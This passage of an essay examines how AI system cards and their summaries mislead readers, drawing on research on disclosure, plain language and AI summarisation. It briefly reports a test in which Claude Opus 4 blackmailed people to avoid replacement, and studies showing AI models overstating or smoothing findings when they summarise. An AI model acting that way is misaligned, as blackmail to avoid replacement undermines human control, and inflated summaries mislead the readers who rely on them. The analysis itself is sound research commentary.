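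The added text was also lower in quality. The number of words in sentences repeated exactly within the same report rose from about 800 to almost 3,300. In the median report, 67% of the words were in sentences that reused at least one eight-word phrase from the previous year's report. Companies often added text even when a rule was less relevant to them, and this text was especially generic.

Anthropic was already writing hundreds of pages of system cards that no law required, so regulation does not explain their growth so far. But lawmakers who add a duty after each incident could make system cards grow as annual reports have, since companies seldom remove old text when new rules come in. A developer that reports to California, New York and the European Union might write three accounts of the same tests. The episode with the auditors suggests that letting developers submit one account to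 all three would save more words than asking them to write briefly.

### How much text a summary can remove

If so much of a report is repetition, a short version might lose little. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, tested this by having ChatGPT summarise company documents and comparing the summaries with the originals. The sample was 1,790 management discussion sections from 339 US companies and 8,537 conference calls in which managers talk to investors, according to Panmure Liberum's *Thought of the Week*, a stockbroker's note.

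Kim and colleagues defined "bloat" as the difference in word count between a document and its ideal summary, which best balances relevant words against redundant ones. Chicago Booth's *The Equation*, from the university where they worked, reports that the documents were bloated by about 70%. The management discussion sections averaged almost 20,000 words, so about 6,000 would have been enough on this measure. The researchers also reported that the summaries amplified the information content of the originals.

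Nikolaev withdrew the latest version of the paper in October 2025. The reason may have nothing to do with the results, but the 70% figure is not safe to rely on. Even if it were correct, it would apply to information that moves a share price. An investor may need only the direction and strength of the news, but a reader of a system card often needs the condition attached to a result, such as the lack of alternatives in the blackmail test. AI-written summaries can also contain errors.

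### Changes that investors missed

Reused text is also a problem because readers who expect last year's wording will skim. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared successive quarterly and annual reports by US companies from 1995 to 2014 and sorted the companies by how much of the wording had changed. They calculated the returns on an imaginary portfolio that bought shares in companies whose reports had barely changed and bet against those whose reports had changed a lot.

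The portfolio earned up to 1.88% a month more than its risk would justify, or more than 22% a year. That figure is for the best version of the strategy and leaves out trading costs. Still, changes to the reports predicted lower profits, bad news and even bankruptcies. Cohen and colleagues found that changes to passages about the chief executive and finance chief, lawsuits and risk factors were especially informative.

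Share prices did not react when a company filed the altered report, but moved months later, when the same information came out in the news or in the company's results. The reports were public throughout, and many investors had a financial reason to read them. Cohen and colleagues conclude that investors did not notice the changes.

This is compatible with Li's finding that share prices did not depend on how hard a report was to read. Investors can get used to a company that writes badly every year, but a sentence added or removed since the last report is new information, and readers can find it only by comparing the two reports.

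Most readers of system cards have less at stake than investors, but find it harder to compare one year's document with the last. The SEC fixes the order of an annual report, so anyone can compare this year's risk factors with last year's. Developers rearrange their system cards and replace their tests, so even a regular reviewer such as Mowshowitz relies partly on the developers to point out what has changed.

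Developers could help with little effort by publishing a list of differences from the previous model's card, including dropped tests and reworded conclusions. Anthropic's change logs cover only revisions to the same card. A list comparing the two models' cards would have shown readers of the Fable 5.1 card that alignment risk had changed from "very low" to "low", even if they remembered the uncorrected summary from June.

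### The plain-English rule

The SEC took a different approach to readers' difficulties. An internal study, the Wheat Report of 1969, had already found that the average investor could not readily understand the complicated prospectuses that companies issue when they sell shares. In 1998 the SEC adopted a rule that required plain English in prospectuses. For the cover pages, summary and risk factors, Li lists six principles:

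- short sentences
- definite, concrete, everyday language
- the active voice
- tables or bullet lists for complex material, where possible
- no legal jargon or highly technical business terms
- no double negatives

The SEC's rule was much more specific than anything in California's or New York's AI laws, and the agency also published a handbook with practical advice.

Researchers have mostly looked for the rule's effects in annual reports, which it did not formally cover but which the same companies and lawyers write. In Li's data, the median Fog score dropped noticeably just after 1999, mainly because the management discussion became easier to read. The score rose again after 2002, and reports ended up harder to read than before the rule. The reports in Li's data also grew steadily longer throughout. Dyer and colleagues similarly found that readability improved between 1998 and 2000, then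 worsened every year until 2013.

The rule may have caused the brief improvement, as both studies suggest, but no American companies were exempt from it, so there was no control group. The studies also don't show whether prospectuses improved more, or for longer. The later decline is easier to explain, because internal-control text was introduced in 2004 and has a median Fog score of 26.6. Much of that text has to follow the wording of an official standard, so asking companies for plain writing probably does little to simplify it.

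Some evidence suggests that plainer annual reports attract ordinary investors. *Measuring Readability in Financial Text* (2010), a Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract, describes an early version of research by Loughran and McDonald, who scored annual reports with a measure drawn from the SEC's plain-English documents. Small investors traded more when the reports scored better. Better scores also went with better corporate governance, so the correlation may arise because well-run companies both write clearly and attract small investors.

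The six principles would have improved parts of the system cards. A developer that followed them would hardly have told the public that its model achieves "a Pareto improvement", as OpenAI did of GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5.5 "improved in biological weapons conversations" could satisfy all six, since it has an active verb, no double negative and no word that a newcomer would need to look up. Readers could still take it to mean that the model had become better at giving weapons advice.

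### A shorter document and the same choices

The SEC later addressed length directly. Mutual funds, which pool people's savings and invest them, had to give buyers a long legal prospectus. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) reports that two-thirds of investors did not read it before buying. The SEC adopted an optional replacement, the Summary Prospectus, which covers the fund's aims, strategy, risks, costs and past performance in two to four pages.

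Beshears, Choi and two other economists tested the new document in an experiment, which they describe in a 2008 draft. Members of Harvard's staff each put together one portfolio of share funds and one of bond funds. The economists randomly gave some of them the full prospectuses and the others the summaries, so any difference between the groups should come from the documents.

The NBER paper *Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* found that people given summaries spent less time on their decisions, but their portfolios did not seem to differ from those of people without summaries. Saving time without choosing worse could be considered a success, but the summaries also failed to correct a mistake both groups made about sales charges, or "loads", which some funds take when an investor buys or sells. Someone who plans to invest for only a month has almost no time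 to earn that money back and should look for the funds with the lowest charge.

Beshears and colleagues found that people did not avoid these charges even when investing for only one month. Their choices would have made sense only if they expected to earn 24 percentage points a year more than the cheapest portfolio, or about 2 points a month, which hardly anyone could have good reason to expect. The economists think people more likely overlooked the charges or did not understand them, although costs are one of the few subjects the summary covers.

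The economists gave everyone a document, so they could not measure whether a short one attracts people who would never have opened the long one. That may be the main benefit of a short system card for legislators and parents. But the result is evidence against assuming that readers will take in a fact just because it is on a short page. Even if Anthropic added the omitted comparison to its summary of alignment risk, some readers would still take away only the words "very low".

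Who writes the summary may also matter. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures* cites a 2019 study by Cardinaels and colleagues, which found that automatically generated summaries were better than managers' summaries and led investors to value companies more cautiously. Developers write the executive summaries of their own system cards, and nearly every softened claim in Anthropic's summary for Fable 5 made the model look better.

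### What annual reports have that system cards lack

All this research comes from a system that has had decades to develop around the reports. System cards have only parts of it.

| Feature | Annual reports | System cards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Yes, with the same numbered items every year | No. California and New York list topics for the required summaries, and developers arrange them as they like |
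| Auditors | Yes, for the financial statements and often for internal controls | No. Outside groups test some models, but nobody certifies the whole card |
| Penalties | Yes, including lawsuits by investors and action by the SEC | Partly. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and New York's fines of up to $3 million begin in 2027 |
| Paid analysts | Yes, at banks and investment firms | Hardly. A few newsletter writers and research institutes review the cards |

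The lack of auditors for system cards probably matters most. A lay investor who understands only the profit figure in an annual report can be fairly confident that an independent auditor has checked it. A lay reader of a system card gets no such assurance, since even METR relied partly on Anthropic's own evidence about Mythos 5. In California, a developer must describe the role of outside evaluators, but it could meet that duty by reporting that they did very little.

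Penalties discourage false statements, but in annual reports the fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every conceivable risk in standard wording. Risk-factor sections contain about one informative number per 1,000 words, compared with 19 in the text unrelated to compliance. If New York enforces its law mainly against omissions, developers may respond with pages of generic warnings. The current cards are long, but they contain many specific results, which legislators should want to keep.

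Paid analysts make long annual reports more useful to people who never read them, because an analyst who has covered a company for years can put its report in context and share the conclusions. Li points out that a report's readability may matter less if investors can rely on analysts. Few people do the equivalent job for system cards, so readers cannot count on the same help.

The experiment on fund prospectuses depends least on these institutions, since it studied how people read a short document about an unfamiliar product. The findings on length and uncertainty depend on them most, because studies of this kind require data on thousands of companies and a regular outcome such as profit. Only a handful of developers publish substantial system cards, and serious incidents occur irregularly.

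Researchers could still apply the method of *Lazy Prices* to system cards on a small scale. They could compare each new card with the same developer's previous one, mark every conclusion that has become milder or disappeared, and check a year later whether those subjects were the ones with corrections, incidents or worse results in outside tests. With so few cards the answer would be tentative, but reviewers could use it to decide which changes to spend their limited time on.

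## Short versions tested on readers: impact cards, medical summaries and AI-written summaries

No experiment seems to have compared people who read a frontier system card with people who read a short version, as one did for fund prospectuses. The closest one concerns AI impact assessments, reports in which an organisation explains what an AI system is for, whom it could harm and how it will limit the harm. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-page card that sums up such a report in plain terms, and describes a test of the card on 235 people.

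### A one-page card against the full report

The team, most of whom worked at Nokia's research arm, began with three focus groups of four people each. Participants listed what a card should contain, then sketched their own. A developer suggested a star rating for safety. A participant with no professional role in AI wanted the card to "tell right away how safe the product is and who certified it".

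The finished card states the system's purpose and its risk level under EU law at the top. It then lists the system's benefits, its risks and the steps taken against each, the data the system collects, and a way to complain. A printed code links to the full report. The team kept phrases to about 8 to 11 words and avoided technical terms, but the first version still had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11, which suits readers aged 16 or 17.

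The team recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each person read a card about one supermarket system and a report about another. One system lets customers pay by face recognition, and the other reads number plates in the car park. After each document, they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. The developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and the public wrote to the company using the system.

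Two of the researchers then scored every email from 1 to 5, without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Gain in standard deviations | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 1.3 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 1.2 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
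| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 0.9 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The fourth column divides each gain by the typical spread of scores within the group. For developers that is (3.53 − 2.17) ÷ 1.02, or about 1.3. Social scientists usually call an effect above 0.8 large, and all three gains exceed that. Members of the public with the card outscored compliance experts with the report, 2.92 to 2.31.

The public liked the card most but gained least from it. They rated its usability at 63 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, a little below the typical product score of 68 but well above the 49 they gave the report.

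The scoring probably favoured the card, because an email had to mention at least two risks and two remedies tied to specific risks to earn a 3, and the card prints each risk beside its remedies. Compliance experts made only slightly more arguments with the card than with the report (3.26 against 2.95), although their scores rose by more than a point. Finding the right facts quickly is still a real benefit. The researchers were also scoring their own design, and some emails may have contained phrases that revealed which document the writer had read.

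The researchers scored emails on whether they described the system, made a clear recommendation, discussed risks and remedies, and were well written, but not on whether they were accurate. One email that earned a 3 argued that biometric checkout would catch a thief who tried to use a stolen payment card. That may be true, but the score did not depend on whether it was. The researchers also did not measure what people believed about the risks. Someone who had read only the corrected executive summary of the Claude Fable 5 card could write a specific, well-argued email about the model's "very low" alignment risk without knowing that the risk was higher than for earlier models.

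The two documents were also much closer to each other than a system card is to its summary. The report covered the same content as the card in more descriptive prose, so the card's readers missed little, whereas the Fable 5 summary left out findings that would have changed a reader's view. The report also can't have been more than a few pages long, since people read it and wrote their email in less than ten minutes on average. The experiment shows that a well-designed page works better than a few pages of dense prose for a practical task. Summarizing 317 pages in one page is a harder test, because nearly everything has to be left out.

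Some participants saw drawbacks to the card's brevity, including a developer who found it "a little simple" and suspected that something was missing. Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards can replace detailed reports. They also cite a 2023 study by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which people without expertise found a short AI model card easier to understand than longer ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. Slightly lower trust could be the right response to a card with few details, though it might lead developers to avoid short cards.

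### Medical summaries that helped

Medicine has better evidence on comprehension because its researchers have asked readers factual questions. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews all the trials of a treatment together, publishes a plain-language summary with each review. *A summary to communicate evidence from systematic reviews to the public* (Santesso, Rader and colleagues, 2015) compared a new format for these summaries with the existing one in a randomized trial of 143 members of the public in Canada, Norway, Spain, Argentina and Italy.

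The new format had a short account of the condition and the treatment, a narrative summary, and a table of effects in absolute numbers. It also rated the quality of the evidence with GRADE, a system doctors use to judge how far they can trust a body of research. With the new format, 53% of readers understood the benefits, the harms and the quality of the evidence, compared with 18% with the old one. The typical reader answered three of five questions correctly instead of one, and the improvement did not depend on education.

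Both documents were short summaries, so the trial shows that the choice and arrangement of content matter even when length hardly changes. Still, almost half of the people who read the better version missed the main points. The systematic review *Plain language summaries* reports that readers of both formats had a poor understanding of what the summary was for. It also describes a study by Silvagnoli and colleagues in which readers preferred summaries of medium difficulty, suited to a reading age of 14 to 17, to simpler or harder ones. That result concerns preference, not comprehension, but it is a reason to be wary of simplifying a text as far as possible.

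A developer could use the new format to report regressions. An entry on one result from the Fable 5 card might read, "In long test conversations about self-harm, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54 times in 100 and Mythos Preview 70 times in 100. Certainty: low, because the difference could be due to chance." Bogucka and colleagues cite research that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". The certainty rating would help lay readers more than this phrasing, because few of them could work it out from the card's margins of error.

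Getting writers to follow a good format is difficult. *Cochrane plain language summaries are highly heterogeneous* (Jelicic Kadic, Fidahic and colleagues, 2016) checked 1,738 summaries published between March 2013 and January 2015 against the measurable parts of Cochrane's own standard, and none met them all. Writers did best on the rule to leave out details of how the reviewers had searched for trials, which 99% followed. They did worst on the rule to report the quality of the evidence with GRADE, which was part of Santesso and colleagues' new format.

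Cochrane's writers tended not to mention how weak the evidence was, even though they had little commercial reason to hide it. AI developers have more reason to hide weak evidence, so a law that only required plain-language summaries would probably lead to ones that omit how certain the results are. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, also cite studies that found Cochrane's summaries generally difficult to read. Regulators who want understandable summaries would have to check them, and preferably test them on readers.

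### Abstracts with a favourable slant

A clear summary can also mislead expert readers. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) studied "spin", meaning reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. They collected abstracts with spin in their conclusions from cancer trials that had found no statistically significant benefit on their main measure. They then rewrote each abstract without the spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other.

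The clinicians had run trials, written papers on them or reviewed grant applications, so they were expert readers. Those who read the slanted abstracts rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The plausible range is 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be trivial. That range suggests an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, much smaller than the gains from the impact card.

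Clinicians who read the slanted version also rated the trial as slightly less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full paper. Some of them may have sensed that the conclusion went too far. Interested clinicians might still not read the paper, however, and a lay reader of an executive summary is less likely than a clinician to notice a problem or to know where in the full card to look.

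The closest parallel in a system card is wording such as "consistent", which made METR's cautious findings on Mythos 5 sound like firm support for Anthropic's view. The trial suggests that such wording can shift an expert's judgement a little. Boutron and colleagues tested only clinicians, so the trial doesn't show how much the wording would shift the judgement of a legislator, since a layperson has less knowledge to check the summary against.

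The researchers in this trial took spin out of published abstracts, but according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, a news report for cancer specialists, they rewrote abstracts to add it. The numbers in the two accounts agree, but a reader of the report would not learn that the spin came from scientists describing their own trials. That is the more worrying fact, and the one most relevant to companies that summarise their own tests.

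### Simpler privacy notices that changed nothing

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the standard advice for making privacy notices clear, including warning boxes for the terms people least expect. They found little or no effect on what readers understood, what rights they expected to have or how much personal information they gave away.

In the experiment, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, people took an online survey about their risky sexual behaviour that was presented as part of research into treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. First they saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, which followed the standard advice (clear titles, concrete examples, active verbs, readable type) to varying degrees. A control group saw a blank screen. The clearest version told people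 that the researchers would sell their answers and pass them to insurance companies. Chilton said that people had been "very pleased" with the policy, and that those who saw the blank screen were satisfied too.

Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosures fail, which might make readers distrust a result that agreed with him. To address this, he and Chilton circulated the experiment's design to colleagues before collecting any data, so they could not adjust it later to suit the findings.

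Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler found something similar in an experiment with 1,441 American users of social media and email. Some read an old, vague policy on Facebook's face recognition or Google's email scanning, and others read a newer, explicit one. Both groups gave the same answers about what they had agreed to, despite evidence that they had read the text closely. Strahilevitz thinks lawyers focus on the wording, while other people fill in what they already believe about the company.

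The contrast with Cochrane's summaries probably has two causes. Santesso and colleagues added numbers and ratings to the summary, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton changed only how the policy looked and read. The readers also had different aims, since people who volunteer to learn about a treatment have a reason to pay attention, while people partway into a survey want to get to the questions.

Readers of system cards could be in either position. A parent who searches for how a chatbot handles self-harm resembles the medical volunteer, and a good short page would probably help. The same parent resembles the survey-taker when a safety summary appears while they are creating a child's account. Legislators want the information but may already have fixed views about AI companies, as the Facebook and Google users did, so an explicit warning might change their minds less than its writer hopes.

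All these experiments, like the study of fund prospectuses, gave people a document to read. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that studies behaviour for governments, describes a study of what people open on their own. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of more than 90,000 American households and found that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement. System cards attract more interested readers than licence agreements do, but a short version that people have to find themselves will reach far fewer of them than the experiments imply.

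### AI-written summaries of scientific findings

Readers can now ask a chatbot for a short version of a system card instead of waiting for someone to write one, and Mowshowitz recommends chatbots to readers who get lost in his reviews. A chatbot's summary of a card may, however, leave out some of the conditions attached to the results.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested this with ten AI models and 4,900 summaries of research, mostly from leading journals. They counted a summary as too broad if it made one of three changes to the original:

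- It turned a finding about a particular group into a statement about a whole category.
- It put a past result into the present tense, as if it always held.
- It turned a description into a recommendation.

In one case, a trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. In a summary of Anthropic's blackmail test, the first two changes would produce "Claude Opus 4 blackmails people who try to replace it", and the third would produce advice to keep the model away from company email. Neither follows from how the model behaved when testers left it two options.

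The table shows the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Of the original abstracts, 20% contained one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also told the model to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
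| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |

Telling a model to be accurate made the problem worse for every model in the table that received both requests, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as trying not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test that explanation. Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, reduced the problem, but most people who use a chatbot on a website can't change that setting.

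The comparison with human writers used 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The human summaries were about as cautious as the articles. Summaries by three AI systems (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) were much more likely than the human ones to draw broad conclusions (odds ratio 4.85, plausible range 3.06 to 7.70).

In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee describe the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which somewhat overstates the difference. When an outcome is common, the odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of probabilities. If 40% of human summaries contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23, which corresponds to 76% of AI summaries. That is nearly twice as many, which is still a serious gap but much less than five times.

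They also recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the share of broad conclusions, from 20% to 40%, and this increase narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis of only 100 of its summaries. Claude did better than most rivals in this study, but the evidence that its summaries were faithful is weaker than the recommendation suggests.

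The method also has limits. It detects grammatical forms, so it can flag a present-tense sentence that is fair because other research supports it. The human summaries came from specialists writing for doctors, so a university press office might have done no better than the models. The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are several generations old.

### What tests of newer models have found

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the view, held by many researchers, that AI has largely solved summarisation. It traces this view to repeated findings that both people and AI judges prefer AI summaries to human ones, and that AI summaries contain fewer invented facts. The preference findings have the same weakness as the preference for the impact card, because readers can't see what is missing and so can like a summary that has dropped an important condition.

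In *SciZoom* (2026), two specialists in AI checked 223 AI-written statements about the contributions of 50 research papers against the papers themselves. They judged 91.7% fully supported, about 8% partly supported and none unsupported. The lack of invented facts is encouraging, but this kind of check covers only what a summary says, so it can't detect a missing result. It would have missed most of the faults in Anthropic's executive summary for Fable 5.

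The most recent test found more problems. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied reports that AI systems write after reading many sources. They use "smoothing" to mean drawing conclusions that are firmer or broader than the evidence the report cites. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support while another searched for anything that qualified or contradicted it. An AI judge then compared the conclusion with all this evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treated scores of 3 or more as materially misleading.

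On the largest of the four sets of questions, 93% of the conclusions by Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more for smoothing, compared with about 60% for Claude Sonnet 5, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 27% to 29% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Severe smoothing, a score of 4 or 5, occurred in 35% of Gemini's conclusions and 2% to 6% of those by the Claude and GPT models.

Claude was among the most cautious models in the 2025 study but in the middle here. Condensing one abstract and drawing conclusions from dozens of documents are different tasks, so this doesn't mean Claude got worse. Still, readers can't rely on one company's model always being the safe choice. The scores also depend on AI systems to find and judge the evidence, so they are better for ranking models than as exact rates.

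Singha Roy and colleagues also found that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. They think this limited reading contributes to smoothing, although Luna did about as well as any system they tested. A chatbot given a link to a 300-page card may likewise open only part of it, or rely on the launch post and news stories, and still produce a confident summary that lists the card as its source. Pasting in the relevant chapter makes this less likely.

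### When a developer's model summarises its own card

A reader of Anthropic's card might use Claude to summarise it, just as a ChatGPT user might ask ChatGPT about OpenAI's. There seems to be no published test of whether models summarise their own developer's cards more favourably. It is reasonable to worry that they do, since a developer trains the model, decides how it describes the company and benefits from a favourable summary. But a favourable summary would not prove bias towards the developer, because the studies of scientific papers show that models also overstate findings by people they have no connection with.

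A simpler cause is that a model may copy the slant of the document it summarizes. An executive summary is the easiest part of a card to condense, and a model that relies on it will repeat its omissions, whichever company made the model. In that case, switching from Claude to ChatGPT would not help much with the Fable 5 card, because the wording Anthropic's staff chose for the executive summary would matter more than any bias the model has toward its maker.

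Researchers could separate these causes with a small test. They could list 20 unwelcome findings in an Anthropic card and 20 in an OpenAI card, then ask Claude and Gemini to summarise both cards. Google competes with both companies, so there is no obvious reason to expect Gemini to favour either card.

| Summary written by | Unwelcome findings kept from Anthropic's card | Unwelcome findings kept from OpenAI's card | Gap |
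|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1 |
| Claude | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 |

With these invented figures, Gemini's gap of 1 suggests that Anthropic's card is slightly harder to summarise fairly. Claude's gap is 4, so the card's difficulty would account for only 1 of those findings, and favouritism would be one possible explanation for the other 3. The researchers would need to repeat the exercise with many cards and many requests, because a model's summaries vary between attempts. They should also test OpenAI's models, and count softened findings as well as missing ones.

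An AI summary could still be fairer than the developer's own. In a study of company reports by Cardinaels and colleagues, automatic summaries were better than those written by managers. But that result may not carry over to present-day chatbots, because the software in the study was much simpler and no company had trained it to be helpful and agreeable.

Having a second model check an AI-written summary is a weak safeguard. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a study of AI-written policy briefs on scientific papers, leading models often accepted overstated claims as fully supported because they paid too little attention to the papers' limits and caveats. A checker that did the same would miss most of the important faults in a system card summary.

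Asking an AI a narrow question is probably safer than asking it for a summary, although nobody has tested this on system cards. A reader of the Fable 5 card could ask, "Which results were worse than for the previous model, and on which page is each one?" A good answer would include the results for long conversations about self-harm, malicious coding requests and the UK AI Security Institute's tests on safety research. The reader could check each page in a minute or two, but would still not know whether the AI had missed any worse results.
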